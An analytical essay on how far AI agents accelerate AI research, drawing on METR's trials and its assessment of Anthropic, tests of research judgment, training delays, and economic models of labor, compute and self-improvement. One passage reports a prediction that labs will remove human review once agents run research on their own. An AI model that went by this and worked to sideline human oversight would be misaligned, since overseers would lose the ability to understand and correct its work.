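Randomized trials don't require participants to imagine working without AI. METR (2026) ran two in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The second began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before and 4% less for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

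A reduction of 18% means that a developer finishes about 22% more tasks per hour, far less than a fourfold gain. But METR considers the second trial's results a likely lower bound on the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason, and one admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

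The trials covered older tools and people outside AI companies, so they do not contradict Anthropic's survey. But they make it risky to treat any of these numbers as the increase in a lab's research labor. The available figures for late 2025 and early 2026 range from almost no gain to an eightfold gain.

### Human review and surplus ideas

When agents speed up one part of the work, the parts that still depend on people take up a larger share of the total. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew. An engineer who spent a tenth of the week reading colleagues' code would need four-fifths of the week to read eight times as much with the same care.

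Anthropic now has an automated reviewer, based on Claude, read every proposed code change. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website. The checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs, so the result suggests that automated review adds something to human review. It does not show how many of the bugs that people did catch Claude would have missed, which the company would need to know before replacing human reviewers.

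Anthropic's staff also used its models to come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company could pursue. Carrying out an idea now takes very little human time, but it still takes computing power, and someone has to decide whether it is worth trying. A lab in this position would gain from agents that could tell which ideas to drop, but little from agents that only proposed more.

AI researchers had expected people to become the constraint. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a gradual path from coding tools to agents that do research on their own. In the first stage, AI speeds researchers up, but the work still has to wait for human oversight. One professor predicted that once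 agents could run whole research cycles, companies would do everything they could to remove people from the process.

The forecasts came from a self-selected group, since 182 researchers received invitations and many of those who accepted came through personal contacts. Anthropic's experience supports the first part of the forecast. The professor's prediction implies that human review may not slow research for long, because a company can remove it whenever it values speed over understanding the work.

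### Tests of research judgment

If agents had good research taste, they could sort through the surplus of ideas themselves. In Anthropic's tests, progress has been faster on work with a clear goal than on choosing what to do next.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | About 3 times as fast (May 2025) | About 52 times as fast (April 2026) |
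| Success in the most open-ended coding sessions | About 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher who had gone astray | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

In the first test, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude can measure its progress after every change, which makes the task unusually well suited to an agent. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't describe real training runs.

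The test of choosing the next step comes closest to measuring research taste. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate an open question, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

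A score of 64% does not mean that the model has better judgment than the researcher, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time.

How often a model would win in ordinary work depends on how often researchers go astray. If they do so in a share *q* of cases, the model's overall rate is

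0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

With a *q* of 10%, the model would have the better proposal 24% of the time. That share would exceed half only if researchers went astray in more than 68% of cases. A lab that let the model make every decision would therefore probably do worse than it does now. But a lab that asked the model for a second opinion could still improve many decisions, as long as its researchers recognized the better proposal.

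The increase from 51% to 64% is also somewhat uncertain. With 129 cases, each score has a standard error of about four percentage points, and a Claude judge may favor proposals that resemble its own. The test also covers only single steps within a project, whereas the most senior researchers decide which projects to start. In the April experiment, where agents worked on a safety problem, people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

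### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Faster engineering matters for forecasts only if it makes the models improve faster. The main evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

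Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The team relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

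The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier results might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than other companies do. Most tasks in the index have clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a lab that is slowing down because of its size. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of code review. A company can lose much of the gain from faster coding to a shortage of reviewers and still speed up overall, especially if it keeps moving people to where work is waiting.

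The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has plausibly made overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August 2026 the company said publicly that it had "not yet" reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. METR's uncertainty range is too wide to determine whether the factor is above or below two.

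### Labor or compute

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But researchers also need compute for experiments, and having more of it could have sped them up.

This is the objection that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, their employer has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

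pace of progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If AI doubles research labor and compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its experiment compute, progress becomes twice as fast. Without more compute, AI would have to multiply research labor by about 3.5 to double the pace. After accounting for the growth of experiment compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI is responsible for less than 50% of the acceleration.

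One could still give AI some credit for the extra compute, since the company might not have bought it otherwise. But forecasters have to separate the effect of AI from the effect of compute, because a lab may increase its number of agents faster than its number of chips.

We could calculate the elasticity of progress to research labor from the lab data if we knew how much that labor had grown. The table shows what METR's estimate of 1.9 would imply for several possible increases in labor, ignoring growth in human staff. In the last column, labor accounts for half of the acceleration (measured in logarithms), which is close to Tadepalli's view.

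| Increase in research labor | Elasticity if labor explains everything | Elasticity if labor explains half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.37 | 0.68 |
| 2 times | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 4 times | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 8 times | 0.31 | 0.15 |

An elasticity above 1 is implausible here and suggests that something else contributed to the acceleration. The other values range from almost no slowdown to a severe one. The survey's fourfold figure compares work with AI to work without it, but Anthropic's staff already used some AI in the earlier period, so the real increase was probably smaller than fourfold. That would make the elasticity higher. The measured acceleration is therefore good evidence that Anthropic has sped up but poor evidence about λ.

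In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

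This fits METR's finding that larger training runs did not cause the acceleration. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab finds better algorithms by running experiments, so what looks like progress from ideas alone may depend heavily on the computing power used to test them. If so, limited compute would still slow a lab that had as many agents as it wanted.

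Kaplan also published how Anthropic's pretraining loss has changed over time. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a large amount of text, and the loss measures how well it can then compress text. The loss isn't affected when companies tune models to particular tests in the later stage, in which models learn to carry out tasks. But it also misses real improvements from that stage, so it can't replace an index of capabilities.

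In ten of the interviews that Field and colleagues conducted, researchers said that computing power used to serve the public was not available for research. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do the work of researchers paid $1 million, which would be a reason to keep the best models inside the company. Ten interviews also included the opposing argument that labs must sell their models to satisfy investors. A lab short of money may therefore have to slow its current research to fund more later.

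Outsiders could judge these constraints better if labs published regular figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. Several years of such figures could show whether the pace of research follows the number of agents or the supply of chips for experiments.

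### Deliberate delays

A lab can also choose to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a general halt to AI development but argues for slowing it enough to make it safe. The essay also announced steps that Anthropic was taking on its own.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

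Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Its effect on the pace of research may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that modeling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because researchers and agents keep looking for better algorithms during the six weeks, and the lab can use whatever they find in the model it eventually trains.

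The same forecasters predict that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the automation of AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. Lifland estimates that this would delay full research automation by about two months and office-work automation by 3.5 to 5 months. In both cases the office-work delay is about twice as long, probably because that later milestone depends on more generations of models, each of which starts its research late.

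These forecasts come from a model with wide uncertainty, and the forecast of the longer delay relies on the generous assumption that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Still, they suggest that a rule about who may do the research slows a lab more than a single pause in training does.

A waiting period of fixed length also delays more progress as a lab speeds up. At twice the old pace, 14 days without the newest model could delay up to 28 days of progress at the old pace. At twenty times the old pace, which is Greenblatt's best guess for the lab with 200,000 AI researchers, it could delay up to 280 days of such progress. The actual loss would be smaller because the lab could keep working with its previous model. Better coordination among agents would not shorten such a wait, but the company could end its voluntary waiting period at any time, and competitors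 that did not wait would give it a reason to.

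## Models of a lab with far more researchers

No lab has yet increased its number of researchers fiftyfold without adding chips, so forecasters have to rely on assumptions about the effect. Their models hold computing power fixed and estimate the pace of research, not the growth of the company's revenue or staff.

### Three imagined companies

Greenblatt and Lifland base their estimate on a third imagined company, smaller and slower than the two already described. All three get the same total computing power, measured in years of running one H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

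| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Ability | Typical of today's leading labs | Like today's labs after rapid hiring | Among the 100 best in the world |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

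The fifty years stand for one calendar year of work by agents who are fifty times as fast as people. The slow company's week stands for a year of work by people fifty times slower than we are.

With a fifth of the staff for a fiftieth of the time, the slow company has 1/250 of the normal company's labor. It also has nobody better than a typical researcher at a leading lab. Greenblatt guesses that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the slow company's progress, so the extra labor makes it at least ten times as fast. The automated company has a 2,500-fold advantage in labor and much better researchers, which should speed it up at least another tenfold. This is how Greenblatt arrives at the best guess of about 20. At that pace, the automated company would make a normal year's improvements to its algorithms in about 18 days.

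The guess of a tenfold speedup from 250 times the labor implies an elasticity of 0.42 (ln 10 / ln 250), and the guess of a twentyfold speedup from 2,500 times the labor implies 0.38. Under the best guess, therefore, returns to labor fall only a little beyond the size of the normal company.

### The symmetry argument

The comparison challenges the view that an automated lab would gain little because computing power would hold it back. If labor matters so little, the slow company should do almost as well as the normal one, which few people would believe. Anyone who thinks losing labor would be disastrous but gaining it would hardly help has to explain why the benefit runs out at about the size of today's labs. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who have as much computing power as we do but think fifty times more slowly and have no one better than our median researcher. The aliens could use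 the same reasoning to conclude that a lab like ours would gain little from its extra labor.

This is a good argument against treating today's labs as a special case, but returns can shrink at every step without any size being special. Suppose that successive tenfold increases in labor multiply the speed of progress by 5, then 3, then 2, then 1.5. A lab anywhere along this path, including the aliens' lab, would lose more from a tenfold cut than it would gain from tenfold growth.

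Greenblatt and Lifland allow for such diminishing returns to adding researchers, so their slow company has a fifth as many staff as the normal one, while their automated company has fifty times as many. Their λ falls from 0.7 for the fivefold increase to 0.3 for the fiftyfold one, which makes the two increases count about equally. But they make no such allowance for speed, which changes fiftyfold in both steps.

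Other differences between the steps also make the slow company a doubtful guide to the automated one. People need time to get into a problem, so they achieve less than a fiftieth as much in a week as in a year. To compensate, Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving the slow company two weeks. The slow company also loses its best people, while the automated company raises everyone to the level of the best. If a few outstanding researchers produce most of the progress, losing them would slow it more than adding thousands like them would speed it up.

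Another objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that labs have adapted to their current computing power per researcher. The slow company has 625,000 chips for each researcher, the normal company has 2,500 and the automated company has one. Researchers suddenly moved to the slow company would not know how to use so many chips. If labs had always had that ratio, they would have automated more of their experiments and learned to finish large training runs in a day. Part of the tenfold loss therefore comes from the sudden change, and the automated company would not see a matching tenfold gain.

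### Experiments near full size

The dispute over fixed computing power is partly about which experiments are useful. Greenblatt and Lifland note that the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025. They argue that research would have run into trouble as compute grew if labor and compute worked well together only within a narrow range.

A commenter answered that the scarce input may be experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If a lab's computing power and its largest run both grow tenfold, the lab can still run only as many near-full-size experiments as before. Small experiments can't always replace them. The models of 2019 were probably too weak to be used to develop today's reasoning models, and many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that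 the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test.

Greenblatt replies that the automated lab could try to build the best possible model with about 10^25 operations, perhaps a thousandth of what it could otherwise use, and run many experiments near that size. This would set the lab back by the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At twenty times the normal pace, it would recover the loss in about two and a half months, but that calculation assumes the speedup that the commenter questions.

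### Number, speed and quality

A lab can increase its research labor by adding researchers or by making each of them faster. λ applies only to adding researchers, because fifty researchers have to divide the work and avoid repeating each other, while one researcher who thinks fifty times as fast has nobody to coordinate with.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, separate the two effects in a simple model. With experiment compute fixed, it implies

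speedup = (speed × number^λ)^α

where speed and number are multiples of their old values, and α measures how far progress responds to research labor when compute stays the same. They set λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5. Thirty times as many researchers then make progress 2.8 times as fast, and thirty times the thinking speed makes it 5.5 times as fast. Together they give a speedup of about 15.

The table applies this formula to the automated company, which has fifty times as many researchers, each working fifty times as fast. It leaves out any gain in quality and keeps α at 0.5, so the last column is the square root of the one before it.

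| λ | Useful labor from fifty times the researchers | Useful labor with fifty times the speed as well | Speedup with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15.5 times | 773 times | 27.8 times |
| 0.6 | 10.5 times | 523 times | 22.9 times |
| 0.4 | 4.8 times | 239 times | 15.5 times |
| 0.3 | 3.2 times | 162 times | 12.7 times |

Greenblatt's guess of 20 falls in the middle of the last column. Most of the gain comes from speed, so the choice of λ matters less than one might expect. Without the extra speed, the speedup would be 3.9 times at a λ of 0.7 and 1.8 times at 0.3.

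The table also helps forecasters avoid the common mistake of counting the shortage of compute twice. Historical estimates of λ often include the effect of limited compute, because the researchers in the data did not always get more computing power when their numbers grew. In Davidson and Houlden's model, that combined elasticity is λ × α, or 0.3, so a forecaster who takes 0.3 from such data and then applies α would make this mistake.

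Davidson and Houlden also collected other estimates for a lab that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able agents working at 30 times the speed. Five AI researchers' answers imply a speedup of about 10 when they were asked for the total, but 28 when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. Another survey asked researchers how much less they would achieve with a tenth of the compute, and the answers imply a speedup of 21. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will have made some of the easier improvements before full automation. The estimates rely heavily on researchers' intuitions, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

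Quality is the hardest of the three to model. Davidson and Houlden cite an earlier forecast of a fivefold speedup from AI that matches the best programmers and a 417-fold speedup from AI that matches the best researchers. If the forecast is even roughly right, research taste could matter more than any plausible change in λ. Better researchers choose more informative experiments, which saves compute as well as labor. But nobody has measured how quality converts into quantity. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would probably contribute little to research, and that nobody knows whether a researcher who is twice as smart is worth two ordinary ones.

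### Waiting for experiments

Faster thinking avoids the losses of parallel work, but it doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. If an experiment takes a week, an agent that works fifty times as fast as a human can do almost a year of human work while it waits. If the result determines what to do next, much of that extra thinking is of little use.

Amdahl's law applies too, with waiting as the part of the work that can't be sped up. Suppose the normal company's researchers become fifty times as fast while experiments take as long as before. The speedup is 14.5 if the company used to spend 5% of its time waiting for results that it needed before it could continue, 8.5 if it spent 10%, and 3.2 if it spent 30%. To reach a speedup of 20 through faster researchers alone, the company could have spent only about 3% of its time waiting. Adding more agents to the same chain of experiments would not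 increase the speedup.

The three-company comparison makes this limit easy to overlook, because the imagined company has fifty years, which is enough time for very long experiments. It could spend five years on one training run using 50,000 chips. A real automated lab would have to complete the same run in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore the advantage of this extra time, but the lab can match it only if the run can be split among that many chips. A commenter objected that ten times as many chips usually don't make a training run ten times as fast, because the chips have to exchange data.

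A lab can shorten the wait by running smaller experiments, or use it to work on other projects. It can also start follow-up experiments before it knows which one it will need. Suppose each experiment has ten possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. Running three rounds in sequence takes three experiments, but running all three at once takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111, and the lab would throw away the results of 108. A lab with a fixed supply of chips could not do this for more than a few rounds.

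More chips would not completely remove the problem. Trammell considers a lab that tries to avoid sequential research by testing every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) versions. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. A lab therefore has to use the results of some experiments to decide which others are worth running.

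### Trammell's ceiling

If λ stayed at 0.7, about 15 million times as many researchers would make a year's progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill, like Trammell, reject such results, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The returns to adding researchers might also fall gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests, crediting Trammell, that a growing population of AI researchers could take on the most easily divided tasks first, leaving each later group with work that is harder to divide.

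Trammell adds "parallelization technology" to the usual growth model, meaning everything a group needs to divide research, carry it out at the same time and combine the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one example, and a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once would be another. In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

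Suppose that λ is 0.7 and that a lab's current tools can keep at most 20,000 researchers usefully employed. If the lab grows from 4,000 researchers to 200,000, its useful labor rises only fivefold, so its pace rises 3.1-fold. A λ of 0.3 with no ceiling gives almost the same result, 3.2-fold. The two models differ if the lab then grows another fiftyfold, to 10 million researchers. Its pace would rise another 3.2-fold with a λ of 0.3, but would not rise if the ceiling stayed at 20,000.

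The ceiling rises as tools improve. Trammell distinguishes three cases for the long run after AI takes over research. In all three, he assumes that the standard model, which has no ceiling, would predict ever faster growth.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Long-run growth of technology |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as useful research inputs | Accelerates as in the standard model |
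| Faster than technology in general, but more slowly than research inputs | Accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | May be faster than before, but does not keep accelerating |

A simplified example shows why the comparison with technology in general matters. Suppose that technology is at a level of 100 and that no lab can raise it by more than 50 a year, so growth can't exceed 50%. If the limit doubles each time technology doubles, a lab at level 200 can add at most 100 a year, which is still 50%. But if the limit triples each time technology doubles, it rises to 150 a year at level 200, or 75%, and to 450 a year at level 400, or 112.5%.

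Trammell suspects that in the past, a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to combine their work did. If so, we can learn little from past records about where the ceiling is, because research seldom reached it. The records could show healthy returns to added researchers until those returns collapse. Trammell concludes that forecasts need an estimate of the ceiling, which hardly anyone has tried to make, but not that the ceiling will prevent rapid acceleration.

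### A large jump in coordination

Trammell expects the switch from people to AI agents to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers a lab can use together, because copies need no training and can share code and experiment logs directly. He adds that AI models presumably won't leave to found competing companies, which keeps their knowledge within the lab.

A lack of variety, by contrast, would slow research. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make copies less alike than they are today, because a neural network is much easier to alter than a person's brain. Agents could then become more varied than a human team.

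A lab can make these gains only once. Agents that already share everything instantly can't gain more from faster sharing, and they still have to choose different problems and fit their results together. To raise the ceiling further, the lab has to invent better ways to coordinate, which is also research and may also require experiments in sequence. Even teams of five agents had trouble organizing their own work, which suggests that labs have not yet made all of these gains.

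### How quickly the number of researchers could grow

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about large populations of AI researchers. The chip industry took decades to expand its research staff 18-fold, but a lab could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They also estimate that effective compute, which combines more chips, better chips and more efficient algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a lab could run 18 times as many agents at the original cost after a little more than a year.

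Genewein and colleagues conclude that rising difficulty may be only a minor obstacle, and that expecting hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers to have a negligible effect would be a strong assumption. Even a low λ supports the second point. An overnight 18-fold increase would make research 2.4 times as fast at a λ of 0.3 and 7.6 times as fast at 0.7. But a speedup can be more than negligible and still be much smaller than the twentyfold one in the three-company comparison.

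A lab that adds researchers faster also reaches Trammell's ceiling sooner. If the switch to agents raised the ceiling a hundredfold, a lab that started at the old ceiling and grew tenfold a year would reach the new one in two years. Genewein and colleagues do not include such a ceiling. They expect agents to need fewer layers of management because an AI chief executive could communicate with every worker, and they think a group's abilities might grow in proportion to its size or even faster. They also write that even fast digital researchers would be slowed by waiting for larger and larger experiments, and that nobody knows whether a group of similar models can gain much from working together.

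### Assumptions borrowed from human organizations

Most values of λ in these models come from human work. In the comments on the essay, Greenblatt described 0.4 as about the harshest penalty he had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineers. Human teams lose output to slow training, meetings and lack of effort, so their λ may be too low for agents. But people also bring different knowledge and habits to a problem, and in that respect their λ may be too high for copies of one model. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that developers have solved this problem. If they haven't, and the agents' errors have a correlation of just 0.01, then by the formula for effective team size, 200,000 agents working on the same question would be worth only about 100 independent ones.

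The fiftyfold speed estimate also includes assumptions about organization. Greenblatt and Lifland include a factor of three because agents work around the clock, and a further allowance because they coordinate better and hand easy tasks to faster, weaker models. A forecaster who uses this estimate and also raises λ because agents coordinate well would count part of that advantage twice.

Estimates of how much compute matters are even harder to apply to the automated company. The surveyed researchers were imagining a tenfold cut in their compute, but in the automated company, compute per year of research labor falls 2,500-fold, far outside anything they have experienced.

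The waiting time of experiments carries over from human labs most directly, because a training run takes as long for an agent as for a human. If anything, records of human working time understate the problem. A researcher who starts a 12-hour experiment in the evening and reads the result the next morning loses no working time. An agent working through the night at about 17 times human speed (the fifty divided by three) could have done some 200 hours of human work before the result arrived.

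## Models of compute limits and self-improvement in a lab

In Davidson and Houlden's formula, each doubling of labor speeds up progress by the same percentage, however few chips each agent has left. Economists also use formulas in which extra labor stops helping when another input is scarce. Models of self-improvement add a feedback that the comparisons of imagined companies leave out. In an automated lab, better algorithms let the same chips run more and better AI researchers. Nearly all of these models describe the pace of research, but one, by the economist Johan Fourie, describes a laboratory's size and how many people it employs.

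### Substitution between labor and compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. The standard formula assumes that σ is the same at every scale. With *K* for experiment compute and *L* for research labor, it reads:

research effort = [γ × *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ). If σ is above 1, labor can make up for a lack of compute. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and whichever is scarcer limits the result.

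Suppose that compute and labor have equal weights, that both start at 1, and that σ is 0.5. Both outer exponents are then −1, so

research effort = 1 / (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*)

With fifty times the labor and the same compute, effort is 1 / (0.5 + 0.01), or 1.96. With unlimited labor, the second term vanishes and effort reaches 2. In a lab that already had fifty times the labor, 10% more agents would raise effort by less than 0.2%, but 10% more chips would raise it by almost 10%.

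| σ | Effort with fifty times the labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 0.89 | 5.6 | about 270 |
| 1 | 7.1 | none |
| 2.58 | 18.6 | none |

The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the ceiling at a σ of 0.5 would be 5.

For years, nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research institute Epoch AI, which used a figure from US manufacturing. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital there at 0.7. But how factories respond to changing wages is weak evidence about how a lab would respond to suddenly having fifty times as many researchers.

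### Evidence from four labs

The first estimate from AI companies themselves comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all. Their method assumes that each lab spends its research budget as efficiently as it can. The lab then buys more of whichever input gets cheaper, and the shift is larger if the inputs replace each other easily:

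ln(compute per worker) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If the price of compute halves relative to wages and labs respond by using four times as much compute per worker, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, labs would respond to the same price change by using about six times as much compute per worker. Extra researchers could then make up for much of a shortage of chips.

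They also tried a version in which the scarce input is experiments close in size to the lab's largest training run. The number a lab can run is its research compute divided by the compute used in that largest run. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more near-frontier experiments.

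Much the same records support opposite conclusions about whether compute and people can replace each other, depending on which price is compared with wages. Compute became much cheaper relative to people, and labs bought so much of it that salaries became a smaller share of spending, which suggests that labs were replacing people with chips. But training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs kept paying for these experiments anyway, which suggests that people could not replace them.

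The data are too weak to decide between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Any other constant ratio would give the same estimates, but both could be wrong if the ratio rose or fell over the decade. The assumption also means the number of near-frontier experiments never varies in the data, although the model is supposed to measure its effect. They warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

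Most of their checks gave similar results, but using a different price for compute lowered the estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and labor weak complements rather than substitutes. At a σ of 0.89, fifty times the labor raises effort 5.6-fold. The difference between 0.89 and 1 therefore hardly matters for a single expansion, but it does matter for a lab whose workforce keeps multiplying, because any σ below 1 implies a ceiling on effort.

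Which version is closer to the truth depends on how much a lab can learn from small experiments. If it can predict the results of a large run from one a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in ever larger models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small runs, and further research could improve those predictions. Agents that got better at making them would let a lab run more useful experiments with the same compute.

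Later work has mostly reused these estimates or borrowed others. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs randomly vary how much labor and experiment compute each team gets, which would be expensive, or save money by using AI agents as the labor. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

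### Discoveries that multiply the workforce

If an automated lab finds an algorithm that halves the computing power each agent needs, it can run twice as many agents on the same chips. A human firm's output does not directly multiply its workforce in this way. A chipmaker that designs a better chip may earn enough to hire more engineers, but it still has to find, pay and train them. The history of human firms therefore can't show how strong this effect would be in an automated lab.

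Some feedback has always existed, since engineers use better chips to run better design software, but automation makes it much more direct. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI research is fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

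In the simplest version of this feedback, the number of agents is proportional to the level of technology, *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* in the idea production function gives:

growth rate of *A* = *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ−β)

Progress keeps accelerating if λ, the returns to parallel effort, is larger than β, the rising difficulty of ideas. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, each doubling of *A* raises its growth rate by 15%. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 7%, and progress gradually slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

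Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the ratio of λ to β in three fields of AI research. If the ratio stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

A fixed supply of experiment compute makes acceleration much harder. If σ is 1, labor contributes only through its weight, so the exponent becomes (1 − γ)λ − β. With equal weights, a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, the exponent falls from +0.2 to −0.1, so progress slows instead of accelerating. For acceleration, the ratio of λ to β would then have to exceed 2. None of the three estimates would be enough, unless the historical data behind them already reflect a shortage of compute.

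If σ is below 1, research effort approaches its ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced runaway progress without AI.

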